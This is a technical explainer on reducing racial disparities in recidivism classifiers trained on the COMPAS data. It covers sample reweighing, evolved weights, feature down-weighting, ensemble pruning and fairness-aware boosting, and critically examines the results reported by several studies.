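A classifier such as logistic regression learns by minimising a loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. Let y be 1 for a person who reoffended and 0 for one who did not, and let q be the model's estimate of the probability of reoffending. With the usual log loss and a weight w for each person, the total is:

loss = −Σ w × [y × log q + (1 − y) × log(1 − q)]

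Ordinary training sets every person's weight w to 1. Giving one person a weight of 2 has the same effect as entering that person in the data twice. *Enhancing Fairness and Performance in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes the method as a form of cost-sensitive learning, because an error about someone with a high weight adds more to the loss.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical features and 50 of them reoffended. The model has to give all 100 the same predicted probability q, and the unweighted loss is lowest at q = 0.5. If each reoffender has a weight of 0.90 and each of the others 1.11, the two groups count as 45 and 55.5 people, so the loss is lowest at q = 45/100.5, or about 0.45.

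More generally, let r be the true risk of people with a given set of features, and let w₁ and w₀ be the weights of those who did and did not reoffend. A model flexible enough to fit each set of features separately learns:

q/(1 − q) = (w₁/w₀) × r/(1 − r)

If the model flags everyone with q above 1/2, it flags people whose true risk is above w₀/(w₀ + w₁). In the example that is 0.55, so the weights raise the effective threshold although the decision rule is unchanged. A decision tree behaves the same way because each leaf predicts from weighted counts. Less flexible models follow the formula only approximately.

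### Kamiran and Calders' weights

The best-known weights come from Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, who called the method reweighing. They wanted to remove the association between group and outcome from the training data without changing anyone's recorded outcome. Their weight depends only on a person's group and label:

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

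The numerator is the share of the data that a combination would have if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is the share it actually has. Combinations that are rarer than expected get weights above 1. For the 5,278 Black and white defendants in the usual sample, the calculation is:

| Combination | People | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
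| Black, reoffended | 1,661 | 0.283 | 0.315 | 0.90 | 1,494 |
| Black, did not | 1,514 | 0.319 | 0.287 | 1.11 | 1,681 |
| White, reoffended | 822 | 0.187 | 0.156 | 1.20 | 989 |
| White, did not | 1,281 | 0.211 | 0.243 | 0.87 | 1,114 |

In the weighted data, 47 per cent of each group reoffended, compared with 52 and 39 per cent in the unweighted data. The weighting makes group and label independent without changing each group's total.

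Kamiran and Calders also described a more intrusive method, "massaging", which changes labels. On this sample, it would relabel 168 Black reoffenders as non-reoffenders and 168 white non-reoffenders as reoffenders, choosing the people closest to the decision boundary. Reweighing shifts the same amount of weight, equivalent to about 167 people in each group, but spreads the change over everyone. For training methods that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders proposed duplicating some records and dropping others in proportions that match the weights.

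If race is an input to the model, reweighing has the same effect as using a threshold of 0.55 for Black defendants and 0.42 for white defendants. If the density of risks were 1.5 in both groups, this would remove about 20 points of the audit's 24.5-point gap and lower accuracy by about 0.6 points. Thresholds of 0.57 and 0.40 would close the gap under the same assumption.

An adjustment that ignored how uncertain each decision is would lower accuracy more than moving the thresholds. Kamiran and Calders proved that when an adjustment flips predictions at random within each group, accuracy falls in direct proportion to the reduction in the gap. For a classifier that is right 67 per cent of the time, closing the whole 24.5-point gap with the best random flips would lower accuracy by about 3.3 points, compared with roughly 1 point for moving the thresholds.

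However, Kamiran and Calders preferred a classifier that predicts without using the protected attribute, partly because an organisation may be legally accountable for decisions that use it. Without race as an input, the weights have less effect. Suppose 80 per cent of the people who share a set of features are Black, and everyone in the group has a true risk of 0.5. A reweighted model that uses race would predict 0.45 for the Black members and 0.58 for the white members. A reweighted model without race has to predict the same figure for everyone, 0.47. The weights then change predictions through features correlated with race, such as prior offences, so a white defendant with a long record benefits as much as a Black defendant with the same record.

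### Why balanced data do not give balanced predictions

Kamiran and Calders claimed only that a classifier trained on balanced data is likely to make less discriminatory predictions. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) points out that this argument depends on predictions closely resembling the true labels. They don't on the COMPAS data, where good models are wrong about a third of the time.

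The weights also balance a population that differs from the one the model will face. Everyone with the same group and label has the same weight, so a classifier's true and false positive rates in each group are the same with or without the weights. Only the mix of reoffenders and non-reoffenders changes. In the weighted COMPAS data the selection-rate gap is therefore:

0.47 × (gap in true positive rates) + 0.53 × (gap in false positive rates)

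This is nearly the average odds difference. A classifier that satisfies equalised odds therefore has exact parity in the weighted data but still has a selection-rate gap in the real data, of about 4 points in the earlier example. Training does not guarantee parity even in the weighted data, because the model still uses age and prior offences, which remain related to race.

Reweighing also leaves part of the selection-rate gap in simulations. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) created artificial datasets of 10,000 people, controlling the size of each group and how common the outcome was, and repeated each set-up 3,000 times. In one set-up, the outcome affected 13.5 per cent of a minority group and 10 per cent of the majority. Reweighing reduced the selection-rate gap of a logistic regression from 4.1 percentage points to 2.1. The remaining gap is almost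 exactly what is predicted by multiplying the difference in base rates (3.5 points) by the difference between the true and false positive rates (about 0.6).

They also worked out which group's predictions reweighing changes more. For a logistic regression that includes group membership, reweighing shifts a group's predicted log-odds by the log-odds of the overall base rate minus the log-odds of the group's own base rate. The overall rate is closer to the larger group's, so the smaller group's predictions shift more. In the set-up above, the share of true cases that the model missed in the minority group rose from 30.7 to 36.8 per cent, which accounted for about three-quarters of the narrowing of the gap in false negative rates. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every set-up and for all six types of classifier, so someone who checked only accuracy and the fairness gap would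 have seen an improvement with no drawback.

On the COMPAS data, the formula gives a shift of −0.21 for Black defendants and +0.33 for white defendants, who are the smaller group. Ionescu and colleagues had medicine in mind, where the danger is missing someone who needs care. In a bail decision, being flagged harms the defendant, so the larger shift harms white defendants whom the model would otherwise have cleared. Whether that is an injustice or a correction depends partly on how much of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

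In the simulations, reweighing also overshot for one decision tree, changing a gap in false negative rates of 0.3 points into a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction. The weights depend only on the labels, so they make the same correction whether or not the model has a gap.

Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Clifton (2021), in *Improving Fairness of AI Systems with Lossless De-biasing*, balanced the data by adding records instead of weights. They interpolated between real non-white defendants who did not reoffend to generate artificial ones, until the recorded reoffending rate among non-white defendants fell from 49 to 39 per cent and matched the white rate. They reported better overall fairness on COMPAS than with reweighing. But their method also lowers the reoffending rate of the whole training set, from 45 to 39 per cent, while Kamiran and Calders' weights leave it unchanged. A model trained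 on the enlarged data will tend to flag fewer people of every race, so the two methods differ in more than fairness. When Zhou and colleagues added white reoffenders instead, which raises the overall rate, the results were less impressive.

### Weights for equal error rates

Kamiran and Calders designed their formula for demographic parity. Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers*, who also tested reweighing over 100 splits and at partial strength, adapted it to equal opportunity. That measure compares only people who reoffended, and they all have the same label, so weights based on labels cannot balance anything. The adapted formula uses a model's predictions instead:

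w = P(prediction) / P(prediction, among reoffenders in the person's group)

In the COMPAS audit, used here as the first set of predictions, the score flags 47.8 per cent of all defendants, 71.5 per cent of Black reoffenders and 50.4 per cent of white reoffenders. A correctly flagged reoffender therefore gets a weight of 0.478/0.715 = 0.67 if Black and 0.478/0.504 = 0.95 if white. The weights reduce the influence of the group whose reoffenders the score already flags more often.

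The weights for equal false positive rates come from the same formula, with non-reoffenders in the denominator. For people the score flagged, the weights are 1.13 for Black defendants and 2.17 for white defendants. Equalised odds requires equal true and false positive rates, and Agrawal and colleagues conclude that no single reweighing scheme can satisfy it exactly, because the two conditions generally need different weights. They suggest interpolating between the two sets of weights.

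Within a group, weighting the loss by label acts like moving a single decision threshold, which raises or lowers the true and false positive rates together. If the thresholds are set so that one of these rates matches across groups, the other matches only if the model separates reoffenders from non-reoffenders equally well in both groups at those thresholds. The COMPAS score ranks defendants about equally well within each group, so reweighting could come close to equalised odds on these data, but it is not guaranteed to achieve it exactly.

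### Searching for better weights

Weights set by a formula do not depend on the model that will be trained with them. An alternative is to try many sets of weights and keep those that work. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared three approaches on eleven datasets: equal weights, the fixed weights of Kamiran and Calders, and weights found by a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection.

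The genetic algorithm began with 20 random sets of weights, each weight between 0 and 2. It trained a model with each set and measured the model's accuracy and fairness by cross-validation, which tests a model on parts of the training data held back in turn. The algorithm then mixed weights from the sets that best combined accuracy and fairness, altered some at random, and repeated the process for 50 generations, giving 1,000 evaluations. On COMPAS, Saini and colleagues treated both sex and race as protected, so each set contained eight weights, one for every combination of sex, race and label. The parity gap was the difference between the highest and lowest rates of favourable predictions among the subgroups, which is a stricter test than comparing Black and white defendants alone.

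The model was always a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and every tree's vote counted equally. The researchers repeated the experiment on 20 splits of each dataset into training and test data. For equal and fixed loss weights, they also trained 1,000 forests per split, changing only the random seed.

They measured performance by accuracy and by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one. They measured fairness by demographic parity and by subgroup false negative fairness, which is the largest gap between a subgroup's false negative rate and the overall rate, after each gap is multiplied by the share of positive labels. The favourable label in their COMPAS data is "no new arrest". If that label counts as positive, as their definitions suggest, a false negative is a person with no new arrest whom the model flags,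 which is a false positive in the audit's terms.

| Pairing | Evolved weights beat both rivals on COMPAS | Datasets out of 11 where they beat both |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and demographic parity | Yes | 10 |
| Accuracy and false negative fairness | No significant difference | 2 |
| AUROC and demographic parity | No significant difference | 7 |
| AUROC and false negative fairness | Yes | 5 |

The COMPAS results differ from the general pattern. In a statistical model of all eleven datasets, evolved weights had a clear advantage in every pairing except AUROC with false negative fairness, which is one of the two pairings where they performed better on COMPAS. Fixed and equal weights did not differ significantly in the same model for either fairness measure. Fixed weights may still change the fairness gap, because the comparison concerned whole Pareto fronts, and a method that trades some accuracy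 for some fairness can produce a front of about the same quality as one that makes no such trade.

Saini and colleagues compared fronts by their hypervolume. Each model is a point on a graph, with its error rate on one axis and its fairness gap on the other. Both range from 0 to 1, so the ideal model sits at the origin. Each model dominates the rectangle between its point and the worst corner, where both values are 1. The hypervolume is the total area that these rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

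On the COMPAS data, the hypervolume can reward a useless rule. A model with 67 per cent accuracy and a parity gap of 0.25 covers 0.67 × 0.75, or 0.50, while a rule that flags nobody has 53 per cent accuracy and no gap, so it covers 0.53. Together the two cover 0.635. A search that can set the weights of all reoffenders close to zero can therefore raise its hypervolume by producing that rule, or something near it. Equal and fixed weights cannot spread along the front in this way, because all 1,000 of their models use the same weights and differ only by the random seed. A fairer comparison would have varied the strength of the fixed weights too.

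The researchers illustrated a related problem with six people in two groups. Before reweighting, the model gives favourable predictions to three of the four people in group B and to nobody in group A, so the parity gap is 0.75. Afterwards, only one person in group B gets a favourable prediction and group A still has none. The gap falls to 0.25, although nobody is better off. Accuracy stays at four out of six because one of the two withdrawn predictions was right and the other was wrong. Saini and colleagues suggest that evolved weights do best on demographic parity partly because this measure can be improved in this way. In recidivism prediction, the equivalent is to flag more white defendants without clearing any Black defendants.

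The fronts also overstate the performance a user could count on. The genetic algorithm searched on the training data, but the researchers then retrained all the models it had evaluated and built the front from their scores on the test data. With 1,000 candidates, some will score well on a particular test set by luck. On a test set of 1,500 defendants, for example, an accuracy of 67 per cent has a standard deviation of 1.2 points from sampling alone. All three methods had the same number of attempts, but evolved weights produce more varied models and so have more chances to score well by luck. A court would have to choose one model before seeing the test results, and the experiment does not measure how well that model would perform.

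### Before and after on the COMPAS data

Two studies report figures for individual models, which makes the effect of fixed weights easier to see. *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360* (Hastings Blow, Qian and colleagues, 2023) applied the reweighing function in AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit first developed at IBM, to five standard classifiers. The table gives the results by race. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on reoffenders and the accuracy on non-reoffenders. The gaps are in percentage points. The positive prediction here is "will reoffend", so the signs of the gaps are the reverse of those in the study.

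| Model | Balanced accuracy, before → after | Selection rate gap | False positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 67.7 → 63.4 | +24.9 → −5.5 | +18.8 → −12.2 |
| Random forest | 64.3 → 62.3 | +15.4 → −14.6 | +11.7 → −19.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 65.5 → 64.4 | +24.8 → +17.8 | +19.8 → +12.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.1 → 63.1 | +21.4 → +34.3 | +11.3 → +23.9 |
| Decision tree | 65.9 → 100 | +15.2 → +17.7 | +12.1 → 0 |

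The logistic regression and the random forest both overshot. The forest's selection-rate gap reversed direction and ended almost as large as before, and its false positive gap grew from 11.7 points to 19.8 against white defendants. The weights alone should cause a much smaller shift, since on the usual sample they amount to moving the thresholds from 0.50 to 0.55 and 0.42. There is only one figure per model and no measure of spread, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference is chance. When the same researchers reweighted by sex instead of race, the gap between men and women shrank for the logistic regression, the random forest and naive Bayes, and none of the three overshot on selection rates.

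Hastings Blow and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 100 per cent for the decision tree, which is not credible on a task where good models reach 65 to 70. They present the tree as the method's main success because its error-rate gaps vanished, but they probably tested it on data it had already seen. The nearest-neighbours model, which predicts from the most similar past cases, has no training loss for the weights to change, so its worse result on COMPAS after reweighing probably has some other cause. Its figures on a second dataset, of personal incomes, were almost identical before and after reweighing, as one would expect if the software ignored the weights.

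Farayola, Tal and colleagues (2025), in *A fairness-focused approach to recidivism prediction*, tested reweighing alone and together with other methods. They used the 5,278 Black and white defendants, with 70 per cent for training, and ran each experiment with ten random seeds. Unlike most studies, they gave their models the COMPAS risk category as an input. The other methods were:

- exponentiated gradient reduction, which trains a mixture of classifiers under a fairness constraint
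- adversarial learning, which penalises a model if a second model can guess race from its predictions
- equalised odds optimisation, which changes some finished predictions to align the error rates
- reject option classification, which changes predictions near the decision boundary

The table gives the size of each gap in percentage points, without its direction.

| Method | Selection rate gap alone → with reweighing | False positive rate gap alone → with reweighing | Accuracy alone → with reweighing |
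|---|---|---|---|
| No other method | 25.0 → 9.7 | 18.0 → 3.1 | 68 → 66 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 3.6 → 3.3 | 8.8 → 3.2 | 67 → 66 |
| Adversarial learning | 5.3 → 6.1 | 8.5 → 0.4 | 66 → 67 |
| Equalised odds optimisation | 4.0 → 3.4 | 1.5 → 0.2 | 64 → 64 |
| Reject option | 27.0 → 8.1 | 18.3 → 0.2 | 68 → 67 |

Reweighing alone removed about three-fifths of the selection-rate gap and lowered accuracy by two points. The ratio of selection rates fell from 2.13 to 1.24. Together with the gaps, these ratios imply that the original model flagged about 47 per cent of Black and 22 per cent of white defendants, and the reweighted model about 50 and 40 per cent. If so, nearly all of the improvement came from flagging more white defendants, and Black defendants were no less likely to be flagged than before. Saini and colleagues warned about this pattern, which the gap alone would not reveal.

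Combining reweighing with a second method mostly narrowed the false positive gap and barely changed accuracy. Farayola and colleagues found that no combination did better on every measure than reweighing, exponentiated gradient reduction and equalised odds optimisation together, which had a selection-rate gap of 3.4 points, a false positive gap of 0.02 and 65 per cent accuracy. Without reweighing, the gaps were 3.6 and 0.3 points at the same accuracy, so the weights contributed very little.

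The paper gives the original model's gap in true positive rates as 0.025, but this is probably a misprint for 0.25. Given the other figures reported for that model, a gap of 0.025 would produce a selection-rate gap of about 0.15, not 0.25. A true-positive-rate gap of 0.25 fits much better. Reweighing therefore probably improved equal opportunity as well, reducing the gap to 0.094 rather than increasing it, as the printed figure implies. In three other cases, adding reweighing to a pair of methods left every figure unchanged to the last digit on both of the paper's datasets, which suggests that the weights never reached the model.

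The second dataset, RisCanvi, covers people released from prison in Catalonia in 2015 and records whether they returned. The original model's selection-rate gap on this dataset was only 5.9 points, and reweighing reduced it to 4.6 while accuracy fell from 72 to 71 per cent. If the groups' base rates were closer together, the formula would give weights near 1, which would explain the smaller effect.

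### Weighting features instead of people

A researcher can also weight all defendants equally and reduce the influence of features that carry information about race. In *A Novel Regularization Approach to Fair ML*, Matloff and Zhang (2022) did this with four features of the COMPAS data: the COMPAS score, sex, the number of prior convictions and age. Each tree in a random forest repeatedly picks a feature to split the defendants on. Matloff and Zhang multiplied the probability that the forest would consider these four features by a factor between 1 (no change) and 0.01 (almost never considered).

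The fairness measure is the squared correlation between a person's predicted probability of reoffending and the predicted probability that the person is Black, with both predictions based on the same features. A value of 0 means the two probabilities have no linear relation.

| Factor | Error rate | Squared correlation with race |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 21.5% | 0.314 |
| 0.40 | 21.2% | 0.287 |
| 0.20 | 21.3% | 0.277 |
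| 0.10 | 21.9% | 0.249 |
| 0.01 | 22.0% | 0.221 |

Each row averages 100 runs. The correlation fell by almost a third, while the error rate rose by half a percentage point. Even at 0.01, when the forest hardly used the four features, most of the correlation remained, because other features in the file also contain information about race. The error rates are surprisingly low for this task. One of the remaining features is the date on which a defendant left custody, which may reveal a later arrest. If it does, a model that uses this date would lose little accuracy without prior convictions.

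The two approaches suit different legal settings. Kamiran and Calders' weights require the race of everyone in the training data, whereas down-weighting needs it only to choose the features and check the result. Matloff and Zhang note that an analyst who already knows which features are related to race doesn't need race data. Down-weighting also treats any two people with the same record alike, but the model loses information that separates people of the same race, such as the difference between a Black defendant with no prior convictions and one with ten. Reweighing keeps that distinction and changes how high a risk must be before the model flags someone. Matloff and Zhang did not report selection rates or error rates by race, so their results cannot show whether a lower correlation would have narrowed the gaps that ProPublica found.

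## Experiments that prune submodels or weight them unequally

Many classifiers, such as random forests, combine the predictions of several smaller models. These submodels make different mistakes about different people, so a researcher can sometimes narrow a fairness gap by removing a few of them or giving them less weight. The same idea applies inside a neural network, where the submodels are groups of neurons. Only two of the four main studies use the COMPAS data, and only one of those reports results for race on its own. The other two studies tested images and text.

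### How an ensemble votes

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, called its members. In a weighted vote, each member has a weight, the weights sum to 1, and the ensemble predicts the outcome with the most total weight. Equal weights give an ordinary majority vote. Many ensembles instead average the members' predicted probabilities and flag anyone whose average is above 1/2. Pruning a member sets its weight to zero and scales up the rest, so it is an extreme form of unequal weighting.

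The members of an ensemble differ because they are trained differently. In bagging, a common method, each member trains on a random sample of the records in which some people appear several times and others not at all. On a task as noisy as predicting arrests, a slightly different sample can lead a decision tree to rely on different features. A tree that relies heavily on prior offences tends to flag more Black defendants than one that relies on the current charge.

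Dropping one member of the ensemble changes the prediction only for people on whom the others are nearly split. Those people usually have an estimated risk close to 1/2, so changing their predictions reduces accuracy only slightly, as when a researcher moves a threshold. Unlike moving a threshold, though, dropping a member doesn't let the researcher choose which group's decisions change, so some of the changes may not narrow the gap between groups.

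### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, but the base rates match those in the COMPAS data. Four members, A to D, estimate the risk of 100 Black and 100 white defendants. The defendants fall into six profiles, and everyone with the same profile gets the same estimates. The last three columns give the ensemble's average.

| Profile | People | Reoffended | A | B | C | D | All four | Without D | Without C and D |
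|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, high risk | 25 | 18 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Black, borderline, short record | 20 | 11 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Black, borderline, long record | 15 | 9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Black, low risk | 40 | 14 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| White, high risk | 35 | 22 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
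| White, low risk | 65 | 17 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The ensemble flags everyone whose average is above 0.5, which gives these results:

| Ensemble | Accuracy | Black defendants flagged | White defendants flagged | Selection rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 67.0% | 60% | 35% | +25 |
| Without D | 66.0% | 40% | 35% | +5 |
| Without C and D | 64.5% | 25% | 35% | −10 |

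Removing D changes the ensemble's prediction for the 20 borderline Black defendants with short records from reoffending to not reoffending. The old prediction was correct for 11 of them and the new one is correct for the other 9, so the ensemble makes two fewer correct predictions out of 200, and the gap shrinks by four-fifths. Removing C as well changes the prediction in the same way for another 15 people, lowers accuracy by another 1.5 points and reverses the gap.

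Used alone, C would flag 40 per cent of Black and 35 per cent of white defendants, a gap of only +5 percentage points. But A and B each have a gap of −10, and C was offsetting them. A member's own gap is therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing it, and a researcher has to test the ensemble that remains.

Scaling a member's vote allows smaller adjustments than removing the member. In this example, the 20 people whose flags depend on D's vote stay flagged until it counts half as much as another member's, when the ensemble clears them all at once. Real defendants' scores vary more, so the gap would narrow gradually as D's weight fell.

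### Discriminative risk

A pruning method needs some measure of bias to decide which members should go. Bian (2026), in *Improving Fairness with Ensemble Combination*, proposed "discriminative risk", the share of people whose prediction changes when only their protected attribute does:

DR(f) = (1/n) × Σ 1[f(x, a) ≠ f(x, a′)]

Here f is the classifier, n is the number of people, a is a person's recorded attribute, a′ is the altered one and x is everything else in the record. The bracket equals 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree. If a model flags a Black defendant with three prior offences but would not flag the same record marked "white", that person adds one to the count. The calculation does not use the outcomes, so mistakes in the arrest records do not distort it directly.

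Bian acknowledges that a score of zero does not prove that a model is fair. The test holds every other feature fixed, so it does not detect effects of race that work through proxies, which are features such as prior offences that carry information about race. Any model without race as an input scores zero. Angelino and colleagues' rule lists did not use race and would therefore score zero, yet they had higher false positive rates for Black defendants.

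Discriminative risk can also penalise corrections for group disparities. Separate thresholds for Black and white defendants, for example, narrow the selection-rate gap by treating people with identical records differently, which increases discriminative risk.

### Can voting cancel bias?

Bian investigated whether averaging several models cancels some of their discriminative risk, as it does some of their errors. For each person, let γ be the winning outcome's lead in the vote, and let φ be the total weight of the members whose prediction changes when the attribute does. A member that switches sides reduces the lead by twice its weight, so the ensemble's prediction can change only if φ is at least γ/2. If the vote is 70 to 30, members with at least 20 per cent of the weight must switch to change the prediction.

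Bian turned this condition into two upper bounds, where E is the average over people:

DR(ensemble) ≤ 2 × E[φ/γ]

DR(ensemble) ≤ 4 × E[φ²/γ²]

The average of φ is the members' average discriminative risk. Since γ is never more than 1, the first bound is always at least twice that average, so it can't show that an ensemble is fairer than its members. The second bound can sometimes show this. Suppose that 5 per cent of the weight switches for every person and the lead is 0.8. The members' average risk is then 0.05, the first bound is 0.125 and the second is about 0.016.

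The average of φ² is the chance that two members picked at random both change their prediction for the same person. Voting therefore helps most when the members' biases affect different people and the votes are lopsided. Recidivism prediction is a hard case because many defendants are near 1/2, where the vote is close. Bian accepts that biases cancel less clearly than errors do. The bounds also apply only to discriminative risk, not to gaps between groups.

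### Pruning with POAF

Bian's pruning algorithm, POAF, starts with m trained members and searches for a smaller ensemble, of at most k members, with both low error and low discriminative risk.

1. Pick k members at random as the first candidate.
2. Choose a candidate at random from the list and copy it, switching each of the m members in or out with probability 1/m.
3. Discard the copy if a candidate on the list dominates it. Otherwise add it to the list, and delete every candidate that it equals or beats on both measures.
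4. Apply the same test to each ensemble with one member more or one fewer than the copy, starting with those that have the lowest combined score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has run k rounds, then return the candidate with the lowest combined score.

The combined score is λ times the members' average error plus (1 − λ) times the chance that two members both change their prediction for the same person, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

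POAF calculates all these quantities on the training data. Decision trees can fit their training data almost perfectly, so their errors there may be a poor guide to which trees will predict well for new defendants.

Bian tested the method on five datasets, including two of ProPublica's files. One has 6,167 people and the general two-year label, and the other has 4,010 people and a label for violent offences. Each result averages five rounds of training on four-fifths of the data and testing on the rest. Bian compared white defendants with everyone else, not only with Black defendants. The table gives the results for general recidivism. All figures are in per cent or percentage points, and the gaps are absolute values. Bagging is the unpruned ensemble that POAF started from, and the last three methods use boosting.

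| Method | Accuracy | Discriminative risk | Selection rate gap | True positive rate gap | Precision gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | 65.4 | 21.1 | 13.6 | 16.1 | 10.6 |
| POAF | 62.7 | 20.0 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 8.7 |
| LightGBM | 68.0 | 7.4 | 20.3 | 22.0 | 4.3 |
| FairGBM | 67.5 | 13.2 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 9.3 |
| AdaFair | 45.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.8 |

POAF lowered accuracy by 2.7 points and the selection-rate gap by 1.7 points. That is a poor tradeoff on this task because, by the square law, moving the thresholds could remove half of a 24.5-point gap while lowering accuracy by about a quarter of a point. Discriminative risk, the quantity POAF was meant to reduce, fell by only 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Bagging and POAF also each have the same values in the results for race as in those for sex, which suggests that the test alters both attributes together. If so, it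 cannot show how much of the effect comes from race.

A second experiment compared POAF with other pruning methods on a new set of bagged trees. POAF reduced discriminative risk from 13.7 to 12.1 per cent and accuracy from 64.7 to 62.7 per cent. It narrowed the selection-rate gap between men and women from 14.3 to 11.0 points, but the gap by race rose from 11.3 to 11.5. Another method, which selects trees for accuracy and for disagreement with one another without considering race, had a racial gap of 8.5 points and an accuracy of 62.5 per cent. The racial gaps varied by three to four points between splits, so the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

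On the violent-offence file, accuracy rose with POAF from 81.7 to 82.6 per cent and discriminative risk fell from 7.0 to 4.1. But the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of reoffenders flagged, fell from 0.30 to 0.24. Violent offences are rare in the data, so the pruned ensemble probably became more accurate by flagging fewer people. The gap in selection rates between races stayed at 3.6 points.

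Across all five datasets, POAF ranks ahead of plain bagging on discriminative risk, selection rates and true positive rates, but its results on COMPAS alone are less favourable.

### Fairness-aware boosting

Boosting trains the members one after another, and each new member focuses on what the ensemble still gets wrong. A fairness-aware version also trains the new member to correct a gap between groups. AdaFair does this by giving more weight to people in the group with the worse error rate so far. FairGBM adds fairness constraints to LightGBM, a boosting program. Because error rates change in jumps and have no slope that training can follow, FairGBM replaces them with a smooth approximation.

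FairGBM has the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy in Bian's table. It nearly halved LightGBM's gaps in selection rates and true positive rates, and its accuracy was only half a point lower. This fits the theory that the first gains in fairness require little loss of accuracy. FairGBM also had smaller gaps than POAF on both measures, and its accuracy was almost five points higher.

FairGBM's discriminative risk, however, was 13.2 per cent, compared with 7.4 per cent for LightGBM, probably because FairGBM narrowed the gap partly by using race, as separate thresholds would. A researcher who chose the model with the lower discriminative risk would have picked LightGBM, which had the wider gaps. FairGBM's precision gap was also larger, at 9.3 points compared with 4.3, a trade-off that Chouldechova's equation makes likely.

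A simpler explanation for AdaFair's zeros is that it flagged everyone as a reoffender. Its accuracy of 45.54 per cent matches the share of people in the file who reoffended. Flagging everyone gives a precision of 0.4554 and catches every reoffender, so the F1 score would be 2 × 0.4554/1.4554, or 0.6258. AdaFair's reported F1 score is exactly that, the highest of all the methods on this file. AdaFair also predicted a single class for everyone on the credit and income datasets, so the set-up may have been at fault. The zeros are not evidence that AdaFair makes useful predictions fairer.

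### Giving members unequal votes

An ensemble that weights its members equally can benefit some groups more than others. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, trained 1,000 neural networks on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays, and combined them in ensembles of ten. When the task was to judge whether a person was over 40, an ensemble was 2.2 points more accurate than its average member, but its selection-rate gap between men and women was also 2.2 points wider. Accuracy improved for both sexes, but by different amounts. On other tasks the gap narrowed or barely changed.

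The researchers attributed the effect to disagreement among the members. Averaging can cancel only the errors that members do not share, so a group on which they disagree more has more to gain. To test this, the researchers built two artificial groups from pictures of clothing. Each input in the first group showed the same picture twice, and each input in the second showed two different pictures of the same type of garment. The second group, where networks can learn different things from the two pictures, gained more. Accuracy rose from 89.4 to 92.4 per cent, while the gap in true positive rates widened from 8.0 to 13.3 points.

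Schweighofer and colleagues then looked for better weights by drawing 2,000 random sets for the ten members and measuring each resulting ensemble. On the X-rays, many had a better trade-off than the equally weighted ensemble, but on the faces hardly any did.

Good weights are only useful if someone can identify them before seeing the test results. The researchers tried choosing the set that did best on separate validation data. It turned out to be close to equal weighting, and it gave no improvement on the test data. They also tried a formula that gives fairer members a larger vote:

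wₙ = exp(−Fₙ/τ) / Σ exp(−Fⱼ/τ)

Fₙ is the size of member n's fairness gap, and τ controls how strongly the gap affects the member's weight. A large τ gives nearly equal weights, while a τ close to zero gives almost all the weight to the fairest member. The best values were around 0.01. At that setting, a member whose gap is two percentage points smaller than another's gets e², or about 7.4, times as much weight. Sampling noise can easily produce a difference that size, so the formula can give most of the weight to a member whose gap is small only by chance. Relying on a few members also loses much of the accuracy that comes from averaging.

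On average, both methods' accuracy and fairness fell between those of the equal-weight ensemble and those of single networks, but the results varied a great deal from run to run. Adjusting the ensemble's thresholds worked better. Schweighofer and colleagues did not use tabular records such as COMPAS. A typical COMPAS test set has only about 1,500 people, so each member's gap is hard to measure and the same formula would be unstable there too.

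### Mixing an accurate model with a simple one

Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, reduce the ensemble to two members, an accurate model and a much simpler one that pulls its predictions towards fairness:

combined prediction = α × accurate model + (1 − α) × simple model

The weight α can be the same for everyone or depend on a person's features. In the main version, the accurate model stays fixed, and training fits α and the simple model together. Training minimises the distance from the accurate model's predictions plus λ times the gap between groups in average predicted probability. A larger λ puts more emphasis on fairness.

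The simple model uses as few features as possible. Zhao and Ng first train a model on each feature alone and keep the models whose gap is below a set tolerance. If several pass, they choose the one that predicts best, and they try pairs of features only if none passes. On the COMPAS data, the selected model uses only the charge degree, which records whether the current charge is a felony or a misdemeanour.

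The method needs only the accurate model's outputs, so it could work with proprietary software. A court could in principle convert COMPAS scores to probabilities and mix them in this way without Northpointe's help. The court would need the defendants' race or sex to fit the mixture, but not to use it.

With a fixed α, the gap in average probability is the weighted average of the two models' gaps. If these are 15 and 3 points, an equal mixture has a gap of 9. The gap in decisions may not shrink. Suppose the simple model gave everyone a risk of 0.5. An equal mixture would move every probability halfway to 0.5 and halve the accurate model's gap, but everyone would stay on the same side of 0.5, so decisions made at that threshold would not change.

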